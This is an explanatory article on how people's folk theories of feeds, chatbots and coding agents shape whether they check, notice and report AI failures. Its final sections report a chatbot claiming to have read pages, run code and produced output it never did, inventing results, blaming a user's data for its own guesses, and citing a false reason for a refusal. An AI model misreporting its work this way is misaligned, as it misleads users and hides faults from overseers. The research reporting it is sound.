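# How users' folk theories of AI models shape oversight and incident reporting

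## What a folk theory is, and where it enters the handling of AI failures

A folk theory is an informal explanation of how a system behaves, which a person builds from experience and hearsay and uses to predict what the system will do. People hold folk theories about household appliances, social media feeds, and artificial intelligence (AI). Someone who works with chatbots or coding agents might believe that one model is better at debugging than another, or that a company has quietly switched its customers to a cheaper model. Such beliefs matter for safety because companies depend partly on users to catch failures. Users have to decide which outputs to check, what went wrong, and whether to report it. Few of them can look inside the system, so they rely on their folk theories to make these decisions.

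### Folk theories, mental models and technical knowledge

The term came to human-computer interaction research from anthropology and cognitive science, and researchers still define it in different ways. *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) lists four definitions, which agree that the knowledge is informal but disagree about, among other things, whether it has to be causal. The choice of definition affects what a study finds. For example, the remark that algorithms ruin everything is a folk theory under a broad definition that includes opinions about a system's effects, but only a complaint under a strict one.

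Willett Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, contrasted folk theories with "institutionalized" theories, which specialists learn from scientific literature or controlled experiments. The distinction depends on where the knowledge comes from, so folk theories can be true, and experts hold them too. An engineer who has read a program's source code has technical knowledge of it, but their hunch about a competitor's program is a folk theory.

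A mental model is a person's working picture of what a system can do and where it errs, and it doesn't have to describe the mechanism. As Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) point out in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, people can work a refrigerator's controls without knowing the thermodynamics, but a mental model must let its holder predict what would happen if the input changed. Researchers can therefore score a mental model by asking its holder for predictions and comparing them with the system's behaviour. Folk theories are broader and include ideas about what the builders want. Researchers who collect them have usually cared more about how people see the system than about whether those people are right.

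In practice many authors use the two terms interchangeably, as Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026) complain in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*. The paper also gives an example of how a small misunderstanding can do harm. Programmers use a file called .gitignore to list the files that the version-control program Git should leave out of its record. A user who believes that a coding agent cannot read the listed files may unwittingly send sensitive data to an outside company. The belief is reasonable, since Git, which runs on the same computer, does follow the list.

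### The thermostat as a worked example

Kempton chose home heating because people learn about thermostats almost entirely from one another and operate them only by turning one dial. He drew on interviews with 30 Michigan households and longer interviews with 12 people, and compared them with automatic records of thermostat settings from 26 New Jersey houses.

Kempton found two theories. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when it is warm enough. The furnace runs at one speed, so a higher setting makes it run longer but does not heat the house any faster. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat flows, as a tap controls water. One informant, whom Kempton calls Bill, compared the dial to a car's accelerator, which produces more power the further you push it. Heating engineers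 consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially correct, and the valve theory wrong. Kempton estimated that 25 to 50 per cent of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. The figure is rough because it rests on his few informants and on surveys of 38 houses in Wales and 43 students in Massachusetts.

The wrong theory worked fairly well for the people who held it. It implies that the heat should be turned up in colder weather, which is good practice in many houses because outlying rooms cool down. It also implies that someone coming in from the cold should set the dial high for a while. This does help, but the real reason is that clothes, walls and furniture warm up more slowly than the air, so the person still feels cold after the air has reached the right temperature. The theory also implies that a lower setting burns less fuel, which is true because a cooler house loses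 less heat. One informant's husband held the more accurate feedback theory but drew a more expensive conclusion from it. He reasoned that turning the heat down at night saved nothing, since the furnace would have to warm everything up again in the morning.

A valve theorist doesn't realize that the thermostat will hold a steady temperature without help. In one of the New Jersey houses, somebody changed the setting at least hourly whenever anyone seemed to be awake. Kempton attributed this to the valve theory, but he had not interviewed the residents, and he noted that a family quarrel over the temperature could have produced the same record. His companion paper, *Homeowner's Models of the Heating System and Heat Loss*, has both interviews and measurements from the same houses. In one of them, a woman he calls Jonelle managed the heat in a crowded household by turning the dial up when people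 were cold and down when they were hot, between 50 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit in a single week. The method worked, but it required constant attention. After a rough correction for the weather, the house used more energy the next year, when a new head of household left the dial at one slightly higher setting.

Jonelle also thought the new thermostat the researchers had installed needed adjusting more often than the old one. Kempton's team checked it with their instruments, called a furnace repair service, and found nothing abnormal. Kempton mentions this only in a footnote and does not trace it to her theory. Still, someone who expects to adjust a device by hand all day has no obvious way to tell when the need for adjustment is a sign of a fault.

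Theories of this kind are also hard to dislodge, because people seldom encounter a situation that would correct a theory that works well enough on most days. Bill had heard his parents' furnace switch itself on and off at night, which the valve theory cannot explain, but he assumed that their thermostat was more sophisticated. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had probably gone back to using his own thermostat as before.

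### Operational and abstract theories

Unlike the two thermostat theories, many beliefs about software describe no mechanism, as DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017) found in *Algorithms ruin everything*. They studied 102,827 tweets from February 2016, posted after a news report wrongly claimed that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with one ordered by an algorithm. They distinguished operational theories, which describe how the system decides (it will favour popular posts, or whatever the company wants people to see), from abstract theories, which describe only what it will do to its users (spoil the timeline, or turn Twitter into Facebook). Of the roughly 10,000 tweets coded by hand, 23 per cent expressed a theory, and about seven in ten of those theories were abstract. The method partly explains that proportion, because tweets are short and interviewers had drawn much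 more about mechanism out of Facebook users.

More specific theories tended to go with more specific complaints. Tweets that named a use of Twitter under threat, such as following live events, contained operational theories more often than chance would predict, while general anger went mostly with the vaguest theory. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz acknowledge that it is unclear which came first, because people may have settled on what they valued and then found a theory to fit. Either way, the difference matters to anyone who has to act on complaints. An engineer can quickly test an operational theory such as "The agent forgets my first instruction once the conversation gets long", but has nowhere to start with an abstract one such as "Every update makes it lazier".

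### What the user sees, and what may have changed

A user of an AI system faces a harder puzzle than Bill did, because several parts of the system can change while the interface stays the same. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The model, which is the trained network, takes in text and produces text but cannot run anything. The software around it, called the harness, runs the programs, gives the model its instructions, offers it tools and keeps the history of the conversation. *Harness Engineering* (2026) defines the harness as everything except the model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a repair step by step. The model proposes running the test, and the harness runs it, adds the result to the history and sends the whole history back. The model then outputs a request to read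 a file, proposes an edit and has the test run again, until it passes. The product is the model and harness together, and the developer never uses either one alone.

Suppose the agent did this well on Monday, but on Thursday it edits the wrong file and reports that it has finished. The company may have switched to a new model, or changed the harness so that it now drops the line naming the right file from long histories. Thursday's bug may have been harder. Or nothing may have changed, and the agent failed by chance.

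A change to the harness is a plausible cause when a model seems to get worse. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 programming tasks in one harness and six in another, though these numbers are too small for the exact ratio to mean much. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared ten models in two harnesses on three kinds of task and found that the harness made a substantial difference, but its size and direction depended on the task. Harnesses also change often. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted 12.4 releases a week for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, against 0.8 for Microsoft's code editor VS Code, and their worked example ends with an update that installed itself. When they ran 35 successive releases of one harness with the same model, the share of bugs repaired did not improve significantly, while later releases used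 nearly twice as much computation. They write that users who notice a decline typically blame the model. Their evidence is half a dozen complaint threads, at least one of which does concern a harness change, so it is unclear how common this mistake is.

Providers offer one fixed reference, the snapshot, which is a version of a model that the provider states will not change and that usually has a date in its name. Some users hold the folk theory that a name without a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, always leads to the latest version. Anthropic calls this a "common misconception", because from that generation on, the undated name refers to a single fixed snapshot. But the belief was correct one generation earlier, when claude-sonnet-4-5 pointed to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. A snapshot also fixes only the model, so a harness that calls it can still change daily.

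A regression is a change that makes a product worse at something it did before. Most users judge whether one has happened by a vibe check, an impression they form by using the product without scoring it. A blind comparison is stricter, because the judge does not know which model produced which output. An evaluation measures the behaviour of a model or product on a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for grading the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that an evaluation of an agent measures the harness and model working together, so a falling score shows that the product got worse but not which of the two is responsible. It also recommends running each task several times, because outputs vary. An agent that succeeds three times in four will pass three trials in a row only about 42 per cent of the time. A developer who gives an unchanged agent like this the same task on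 three days will see at least one failure more often than not, and may well conclude that somebody has changed it.

### From checking to fixing

Oversight is when people check, approve and correct an AI system's work. They can report what they find in an incident report, an account of a failure or harm sent to someone with the power or duty to act on it, such as the company, a public database or a regulator. Sometimes users go further and find, test and publicise harmful behaviour among themselves during ordinary use, which researchers call an everyday audit. There are seven steps between a failure and its repair, and a belief can change the outcome at each.

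1. The user checks the output or lets it through: a developer who thinks the agent dependable on small repairs approves them unread.
2. The user notices the failure or overlooks it: someone who expects invented function names looks for those and may miss a deleted test.
3. The user explains the failure: a developer who thinks of the product as "the model" has no place in the explanation for a faulty harness.
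4. The user reports it or stays silent: a person who blames their own wording, or believes that the company made the change on purpose, sees little point in writing.
5. The company sorts the report: staff who believe that users always say a product has got worse will put one more such message at the bottom of the pile.
6. The company looks for the cause: engineers who are sure that the model has not changed may stop once they have confirmed it.
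7. The company fixes the fault: engineers repair what they believe to be the cause, and users who suspect the company's motives may not believe that anything has improved.

Failures lost at the early steps stay lost, because a company cannot sort a report that nobody wrote. The later steps are difficult because of the volume of reports. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted 31 new issues a day for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, whose maintainers had closed 54 per cent of the total by the end of the study period. Automatic tests did not remove the need to read complaints in the harness that the researchers followed through its 35 releases, because every example of declining quality they documented there had passed all of the project's own checks.

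## Folk theories of social media feeds and recommenders

Researchers were collecting folk theories of social media years before most people had used a chatbot. A feed's ranking algorithm chooses which posts a user sees and in what order. Users see its output but not how it works, and the company can change it without telling them, just as the maker of a coding agent can.

### Users who did not know about the filter

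Some people had no theory of the algorithm because they did not know it existed. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to resemble the US population in age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. They asked each person whether a public story posted by a hypothetical friend would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5 per cent) believed that it would, because they thought the feed contained everything their friends posted. They attributed missed posts to scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely.

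The researchers then showed participants what Facebook had left out. Their program, FeedVis, collected up to a week of posts from all of a person's friends and displayed them beside the posts that had reached that person's feed. Another screen sorted friends by how many of their posts had appeared. Eleven of the 25 participants discovered that they had misjudged their friends. Seven had assumed that friends who never appeared in the feed simply did not post. A few thought a friend had left Facebook or had chosen not to share things with them, and the participant quoted in the paper's title had concluded that they and a friend weren't close. These users had noticed that their friends were absent from the feed but attributed it to the friends, so they had no reason to complain to Facebook.

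Participants who knew that Facebook filtered their feed used the site more actively than those who did not know, but they had not been members noticeably longer and did not have more friends or a larger share of posts hidden from them. All seven people who ran a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, because Facebook told them how many people each of their posts had reached. None of the six who had never used a feed setting knew. Most of those who knew had compared how often different friends appeared, and seven had reasoned that there was too much material to show. The study is too small, and its evidence too indirect, to establish whether active use leads people to discover the filter or whether curious people are more likely both to use the site actively and to discover the filter.

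Many participants were angry at first, but 21 of the 40 came to appreciate the filter during the session, once they saw how much of the hidden material was birthday greetings and other people's exchanges. When allowed to rearrange the results, they moved 43 per cent of their friends to a different level of visibility but only 17 per cent of the individual posts. Two to six months later, 30 of them answered an email, and 83 per cent of those who replied said they had changed how they used Facebook, such as by choosing their "likes" more carefully. Of the 30, 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and one had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her.

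### Ten theories of the Facebook feed

Participants began to explain what they saw as they looked through FeedVis, and the team saved those explanations for a later paper. *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016) reports ten folk theories from interviews with 40 users. Quartz lists all ten in *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious*. According to the personal engagement theory, the more you interact with someone, the more of their posts you see. The global popularity theory is that posts with many likes and comments spread further, and the format theory is that plain text reaches more people than photographs or video. Believers in the control panel theory thought their own settings, such as hiding a horoscope, shaped the feed. Others thought Facebook picked posts at random, or that it knew nearly everything about them, a belief the researchers named the Eye of Providence.

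*First I “like” it, then I hide it* calls the visible hints in an interface such as FeedVis "seams". With these hints, users could develop theories quickly, and they made plans based on them. However, the hints showed only which posts Facebook had hidden, and users had to guess why, so a quickly formed theory was not necessarily a good one.

Few of the ten theories suggested a way for people to change their feeds. When the researchers asked participants how they would gain control of their feeds, they used only two of the theories, personal engagement and the control panel, and eight of the 40 could think of no method. One woman, asked how she would get a cousin's story to appear, said, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!" A wrong theory can also lead people to blame the wrong person. Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research on users who blocked new mothers for posting too many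 baby pictures, when the pictures filled the feed because they were popular with other users.

### Theories of an algorithm nobody had used

Unlike the Facebook participants, whom researchers had asked for their theories, the Twitter users who protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter in February 2016 theorised unprompted, about a ranking algorithm they knew only from a rumour. DeVito and colleagues found a link between detailed theories and specific complaints. For example, among the hand-labelled tweets that accused Twitter of a cash grab and contained a theory, 69 per cent said that the algorithm would show whatever Twitter wanted people to see. The detailed tests of the link used labels from a classifier that was only moderately good at telling kinds of complaint apart, but the overall association also holds in the hand-labelled tweets.

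Some users tweeted that the algorithm threatened a specific use of Twitter, such as following a match live. Nearly half of the theories in these tweets were only that the algorithm would end chronological order, with no account of how it would choose posts. Users can therefore describe a harm precisely even when their theory of the algorithm is vague, and a company that dismisses the theory may miss the harm.

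The rumour was also partly right. Twitter released an algorithmic timeline as an optional feature in the middle of the same month, according to Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet culture. DeVito and colleagues call the news report false because Twitter did not replace its chronological timeline.

### Where the theories come from

For *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 around a university in the American Midwest. They wrote on cards each factor that a participant thought might affect who saw a post, then asked the participant to arrange the cards into a picture of how Facebook, Instagram or Twitter worked. They then added cards with factors from earlier research to see whether the participant changed the picture.

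Nearly nine in ten participants drew on their own experience of the platform, and half combined it with what they had heard or read elsewhere. Some reasoned carefully from experience. For example, an exchange student whose friends were mostly in Singapore rejected the idea that Instagram favours people nearby, because posts from friends in the United States did not come first. Others made looser inferences, including one participant who took a button for hiding similar content as proof that Facebook must rank posts by their content.

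Participants often became convinced of a theory through hearsay. One had suspected since high school that likes and comments shaped the Facebook feed, and became sure when a boyfriend, who had read it in a Reddit post, said so. Participants who checked one source against another in this way were trying to be careful, but agreement between two people who cannot see inside the system adds little evidence if both are repeating the same story.

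The researchers classed 17 of the 28 participants' theories as malleable, eight as rigid and three as unclear. One participant who had stated a theory as fact called it a guess when the interviewer pressed, so a confident tone is a poor guide to how firmly someone holds a theory. Participants with rigid theories relied mainly on their own observation of the platform and were little influenced by others. These proportions may not hold for users in general, because the sample was small and included only young people near one university.

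### Adapting when the platform changes

A folk theory that worked last month can fail after a platform update. In *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, DeVito (2021) followed 25 LGBTQ+ social media users for seven weeks in 2019, using weekly written or drawn exercises and a closing interview. Many of them could be harmed if a post reached the wrong relative, so they had good reason to watch how platforms distributed their posts.

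DeVito sorted their theories into four levels of complexity. People at the lowest level, basic awareness, know that some automatic system is at work; one participant called it "internet magic". At the next level, causal powers, people can name an effect of the system, such as choosing which posts appear. People with mechanistic fragments can list factors they think matter, and people with mechanistic ordering also have an idea of how those factors combine. For example, they might think that a post first has to come from a close friend and only then competes on likes.

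Every participant had noticed changes, but many could not tell what kind. When DeVito asked about changes to the algorithm, slightly under half of the answers described changes to the interface or its features. DeVito suggests that a visible redesign is easier to notice and may draw attention away from changes behind the scenes. One participant, who was getting fewer reactions than five years earlier, could not tell why from the reactions alone: "Algorithm must have changed or my friends don't get on as much?"

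How people responded to a change depended partly on what they thought the platform was for, which DeVito calls its perceived spirit. If the change fit that purpose, they tried to adapt. If it did not, people with simpler theories used the platform less or left. One participant, who had valued Tumblr as a place to explore sexuality, left after it banned adult content. Some people with more detailed theories also withdrew, but others resisted the change. A user who believed that Facebook now favoured the friends they contacted most sought out neglected friends and liked their old posts. A company that hears only from people who stay and argue may therefore misjudge who was unhappy.

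One participant ran an experiment that resembled an everyday audit. The participant and nine friends picked pages, groups and people that they had in common. Three of them used only Facebook's "like" reaction, three used only "love", three reacted as they normally would, and one did not react at all. They charted what appeared in their feeds and concluded that "love" made posts from the same source appear more often. This was more systematic than casual observation, but with only three people using each reaction rule, ordinary differences between their feeds could have produced the same result. DeVito did not check the conclusion, and counted any change that a participant perceived. The study therefore describes how people respond to their theories, but does not establish how often the theories were right.

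### Training a recommender, and being judged by it

Users of music and video services also form theories about why recommendations seem to suit them. Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues (2020), in *Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify*, conducted 30 interviews and four focus groups with 22 users in Costa Rica, and asked people to draw how they thought the recommendations worked. In one of the two main theories, Spotify was a social being that watches its listeners and recommends music based on what it learns. In the other, it was a machine that gives good results to those who train it properly. A listener who holds the second theory has more reason to blame a run of bad songs on their own careless clicks.

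Some folk theories about TikTok concern the user's identity. *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity* (2021), by Nadia Karizat and colleagues, describes the "identity strainer theory", the belief that the feed filters out people with certain social identities. *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?* (2025) builds on this idea in a study of how Black femme creators experience and resist TikTok's content moderation. Someone who holds the identity strainer theory will take a sudden fall in views as a sign of discrimination, while someone who believes that users train the feed might blame a poor choice of hashtags.

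Personalised systems are also unusually hard to test from outside. Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) point out that algorithms change with the data they receive, and cite Karizat's description of this process as co-production, in which people affect what the algorithm shows them and what it shows them affects their beliefs about it. A user who clicks on gardening videos for a week to see whether training works changes the feed while testing it.

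### Predicting 25 ranking algorithms

None of these studies could test whether the theories were correct, because the companies keep their ranking systems secret. Facebook's system alone used close to 100,000 factors at the time of the FeedVis study. Popowski and colleagues avoided this problem by building their own algorithms. They pre-registered the experiment, publicly recording their hypothesis and methods in advance.

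1,250 people in the United States each saw a set of political posts from Twitter/X ranked by one of 25 algorithms, with the highest-ranked posts at the top and very low-ranked ones at the bottom. Nobody told them how the algorithm worked. They then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher, first in practice rounds with feedback and then without feedback. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

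The researchers proposed that people can predict an algorithm only if it meets three conditions. They included at least two algorithms for each combination of met and unmet conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | An algorithm that fails only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The idea behind the ranking comes readily to mind | Puts posts with the most first-person pronouns at the top |
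| Compact | The ranking follows one idea, or several that people treat as one | Favours good writing in posts with more likes than the median, and bad writing in the rest |
| Aligned | The person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way | Favours caring posts, but uses a model that is only moderately good at recognising them |

Participants were right 85 per cent of the time when the algorithm met all three conditions and 54 per cent of the time when it did not. They scored higher on the hardest algorithm that met all three (79.6 per cent) than on the easiest that did not (61.6 per cent). The combination of all three conditions had a significant effect, but the statistical analysis found no evidence that meeting only one or two helped.

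An algorithm's technical complexity affected participants' ability to predict it much less than one might expect. One algorithm counted first-person pronouns, which takes only a few lines of code, but the pattern never occurred to most participants because people do not look at pronouns when they read political posts. Another used writing-quality scores from GPT-4o, a large language model whose calculations no participant could have followed. Participants could predict this algorithm because the scores mostly agreed with their own sense of good writing. Similarly, they could predict a neural network that scored posts for severe toxicity.

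Participants could predict well without a correct theory. In the posts used to test the algorithm that ranked by likes, ranking by replies, retweets or views would have produced the same order, so people who believed in any of these could score perfectly. Rankings by writing quality and by lack of toxicity agreed on 85 per cent of pairs. Two participants predicting the algorithm that counted pronouns got nearly everything right by assuming that it ranked posts 15 to 17 days old lower, a pattern that was a coincidence in the sample. Like the valve theory of the thermostat, such theories work only while the factor a person believes in stays correlated with the one the algorithm uses. Someone who has predicted a feed successfully for months may be baffled when a small change breaks the correlation, and may think the change was large.

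When people had no good theory, they relied on what they could see on the screen. In the conditions where the algorithm ignored likes, views and similar counts, 44 per cent of participants still thought that it used them. More than 50 participants described adding factors to their first idea after a practice question disproved it. Most of the theories with several factors were lists that did not explain how the factors combined, so they were hard to refute and not much use for prediction. Participants whose theory was completely wrong scored 55 per cent on average.

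People evidently propose engagement theories whether or not they are true, so the popularity of these theories among Facebook users is weaker evidence that they are correct. Popowski and colleagues note, however, that most large platforms do rank partly by engagement, so on a real feed such theories will often be partly right. The experiment was easier than real life in that the algorithms stayed fixed, did not personalise anything, and were tested by comparing posts from the extremes of the ranking. It was harder in that participants had about 20 minutes, while a real user has months. The researchers expect many commercial feeds to fail on compactness because they combine so many aims. They also caution that predicting an algorithm's errors is a different task from predicting its normal behaviour, and may require some knowledge of its internal workings.

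### Disputes over hidden demotion

Whether users are right matters most when they accuse a company of something it denies, such as shadowbanning, which means making a person's posts less visible without telling them. Creators often suspect it when their views collapse, and platforms have repeatedly denied doing it.

Kelley Cotter, who studied this dispute among Instagram influencers, argues that such denials can amount to "black box gaslighting", in which people are led to doubt their own perceptions. She argues that because only the company can inspect the algorithm, the public treats it as the authority on what the algorithm does. Influencers have only their own figures and one another's. When the company says that nothing of the kind is happening, they begin to distrust what they have seen, and outsiders have a reason to ignore them. The company can therefore weaken a correct criticism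 without producing evidence against it. A denial may even be accurate on a narrow reading, if the company lowered the ranking of a whole category of posts without singling anyone out. AI companies face similar suspicion when they deny having made a model worse.

The main reply is that many of these observations are mistaken. Views fall for many reasons, including worse posts, more competition and chance, and a creator can see the fall but not its cause. Research on feeds gives this reply some support. DeVito's participants often confused changes to the interface with changes to the algorithm, and almost half of the participants in the relevant conditions of the 25-algorithm experiment thought likes and views had an influence when they had none. Talk among creators can make the problem worse, because those who lost views discuss it and the others have no reason to.

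Mistakes of this kind do not show that users are generally too suspicious, because users also make the opposite error. Facebook was hiding posts from the 25 people in Champaign who did not know about its filter, and they blamed their friends and themselves. Cotter's argument concerns who gets believed when nobody outside the company can check, so it does not depend on every accusation being true.

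FeedVis could check which posts the feed had left out because Facebook's API supplied both the posts friends had written and the posts that had reached the feed. A creator who suspects a shadowban usually has only a view count, and can't tell from it whose feeds left the post out or why.

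## Folk theories of chatbots and voice assistants

Unlike users of a social media feed, who have only the posts to reason from, chatbot users can also ask the chatbot about itself, but its answers may be false. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) includes a conversation in which a user gave an assistant links to two data files and asked it to compare them. The assistant asked for the files as attachments, but when the user asked how to attach them, it replied that it could not receive files.

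Conversation also leads people to treat a system somewhat like a person. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment in which participants estimated numbers with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight when it came with an explanation or when they could ask for one, and less weight when the explanation contained signs that the advice was poor, so they were paying attention to the content of the explanations. However, an explanation is more text from the same model, and it may not describe how the model arrived at its number.

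### Learning to speak to Siri

Well before ChatGPT, people had trouble working out what a talking system could do. For *Like Having a Really Bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 regular users of Siri, Google Now and Cortana, and found their expectations "dramatically out of step" with how these voice assistants worked. The interviews took place between November 2014 and February 2015, when people mostly used the assistants to check the weather and set reminders.

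All 14 users told Luger and Sellen that they had learned to economise on language. They typically began with ordinary speech, such as asking whether to take an umbrella, and then simplified the request until it worked. They commonly cut requests down to keywords, spoke more slowly or changed their accent. One described exaggerating his pronunciation and repeating himself "until it works out what I mean". Users who can get around an assistant's failures by changing how they speak have less reason to report them.

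### How people build theories of chatbots

*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to study laypeople's theories of chatbots such as ChatGPT. The theories covered how a chatbot works and where its knowledge comes from, what characteristics it has, and what users can expect of it. Participants formed them by drawing conclusions from using chatbots, comparing chatbots to familiar objects, and interpreting terms such as "machine learning". They then used their theories to decide how to interact with the chatbot.

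People can get the wrong idea about AI from technical terms. "Hallucination" is the usual name for an AI system making things up. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what it meant. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses their data, 51 per cent knew, 21 per cent thought it meant that the AI was creating images in its mind, and 18 per cent thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI.

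### Six misconceptions, each partly true

Experts also have folk theories of chatbots. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) collects examples from researchers, journalists and academic publishers, and argues that each misconception comes from treating something true as a complete account. Two of the six misconceptions each consist of a pair of opposite errors.

| Misconception | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
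|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete | Initial training teaches the model to predict the next word or piece of a word | The product can use those predictions to operate tools, and feed the results back to the model |
| It produces the average of the internet | The model learns which text is likely to follow which | Bland answers mostly reflect the company's settings and instructions |
| It just memorises its training data | It sometimes reproduces passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
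| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | Chatting does not change the model | The product can store information separately and give it to the model later |
| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral model | Some products do have separate filters | Safety training changes the same numbers in the model that hold its knowledge |
| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | It can do many tasks without a human-like mind | Skill at a task is different from having beliefs or intentions |

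Several of these errors come from confusing the model with the product. Lin therefore recommends describing a system's tools, stored information and settings when making claims about what it can do. The last row is more contentious because Lin's position that current models lack human-like understanding is partly philosophical.

### Looking answers up in a database

The third misconception, that a chatbot only retrieves stored text, is common among the public. The Searchlight survey asked what a chatbot does when it answers a question. Forty-five per cent said that it was "looking up the exact answer in a database", 28 per cent that it was guessing which words should come next, 21 per cent that it was following a script of prewritten responses, and 6 per cent that a human was writing each answer. Regular AI users did no better; 44 per cent chose the database answer and 27 per cent chose guessing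 words.

The survey's correct answer, guessing the next word, is close to the first misconception on Lin's list. Both can be right, because the survey answer describes the model and Lin objects to using it to describe the whole product. When a chatbot has web search, the harness looks up pages and adds them to the text given to the model, which then writes an answer. Lin reports that supplying retrieved material in this way raised the factual accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 33 to 49 per cent on a test called FreshQA. Someone who thinks that a chatbot looks things up is therefore partly right about a product with search, but is wrong to expect an exact answer, because the model can still misreport what the harness found.

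*How do people think AI works?* warns that people who believe chatbots look up answers in a database are likely to trust them too much. Its survey did not test this, and people can expect errors without understanding what causes them. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Seventy-four per cent agreed that even a definitive answer from an AI might be wrong, and only 9 per cent agreed that an AI connected to the internet would never make things up.

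A minority held beliefs that could lead them to blame the user for a false answer. Eom and colleagues found that 18 per cent agreed that AI would always tell the truth if the prompt was well written, and 15 per cent agreed that it made things up only when someone used it in a bad way. For each statement, about a third neither agreed nor disagreed.

### What programmers assumed their assistant could do

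O'Brien and colleagues looked for signs of users' beliefs in what they typed to a chatbot, rather than in survey answers. They used WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations, held between April 2023 and May 2024, with a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. Because the chatbot's code is public, the researchers knew that it passed only text between the user and the model. It could not search the web, run programs, or remember earlier conversations.

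The researchers first brainstormed possible misconceptions and looked for them in 500 random conversations about Python programming. Annotators often disagreed. For example, a user who asks whether a program "works" may expect the assistant to run it, or only to read it. The team dropped the ambiguous categories and kept eight that left clear evidence in a prompt, such as a web link with an instruction to read the page.

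They then screened 11,429 conversations containing Python code. Two language models picked candidates, a third labelled them, and a researcher checked every remaining conversation. After removing duplicates and conversations not fully in English, the team had 754 candidates, of which 450 contained at least one request that assumed an ability the chatbot lacked. The last column of the table gives the share of conversations in which the assistant explicitly said it could not do something, for the four common categories.

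| Assumed ability | Example of a request | Conversations | Explicit refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the web | Use this linked page as a reference | 221 | 25.3% |
| Calculating | Work out this integral | 85 | 25.9% |
| Running code | Run the program and test whether it works | 84 | 35.7% |
| Producing images or sound | Draw a picture of this function | 62 | 62.9% |
| Remembering earlier conversations | Remind me what I told you before | 8 | |
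| Using the user's computer | Copy the code to my clipboard | 7 | |
| Knowing about events after training | Update this code for the latest version | 6 | |
| Clearing the conversation on command | "clear" | 5 | |

The 450 conversations are about 4 per cent of those screened. That is a minimum, because the language models may have missed cases and the researchers counted only clear ones. Coders using a broader list of misconceptions flagged 50 of the 500 conversations in the earlier random sample.

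Users who ask a chatbot to do something it cannot do do not necessarily believe that it can. Some may have been testing the chatbot, and others may have pasted in homework without thinking about which parts it could do. At least 17.6 per cent of the 450 conversations looked like coursework. O'Brien and colleagues counted calculations as requests for a missing ability even when the answer was right, because a text-only model has no calculator and may fail on a harder sum.

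### How the assistant responded

The clearest response was a refusal, such as a statement that the assistant could not browse the web. A simple search for such phrases found at least one in 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7 per cent), but it missed refusals that were worded differently. Some refusals also gave the wrong reason. In one, the assistant declined to extract data from a website, saying that doing so was unethical, and did not tell the user that it had no web access.

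In other conversations the assistant answered with a warning, such as that its training data ended on a certain date. Sometimes it replaced the task with one it could do, such as writing a program to draw the graph the user had asked for. It often answered sums and questions about short programs without saying how it got the answer. Its answers to the easy ones were probably right, so users had no sign that it had not run any code.

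The most misleading responses described work the assistant had not done. It summarised web pages it had not read, said it had tested code, and said it would remind a user about a phone call in two days. When another user asked it to pick a random number, it replied that "the random function returned the number 3". After the user pressed it on whether any such function had run, it said the numbers were "purely hypothetical".

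Invented details can also make a fault look like the user's mistake. One user linked to a weather dataset and asked for a program to analyse it. The assistant could not open the link, so it guessed the column names, and the program failed. It then told the user to check that the dataset had loaded correctly and contained those columns.

The chatbot refused most often when the user wanted a picture or sound, which a text-only chatbot can hardly fake. It refused much less often when the user wanted it to read a web page, since it could easily make up a summary. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers left out users who seemed content to receive a program when they wanted pictures, calculations or running code. This raised the share of refusals in the remaining conversations.

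Users were also more likely to repeat requests that the chatbot could fake. The researchers counted each internet address as one person. Of the 144 people who asked the chatbot to read the web, 26 did so in more than one conversation, compared with none of the 62 who asked for images or sound. An obvious failure may have corrected these 62 users' beliefs about what the chatbot could do, or it may have led them to stop using it. It is impossible to tell which from the logs.

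### A program that never ran

One WildChat conversation illustrates how a belief about running code can hide a failure. A user gave the assistant eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The assistant wrote a program to try every combination and, below it, a block labelled "Output" with two answers: 30 + 105 + 248 + 6 and 248 + 101 + 26 + 14. Both add up to 389, but 6 and 14 were not among the eleven numbers.

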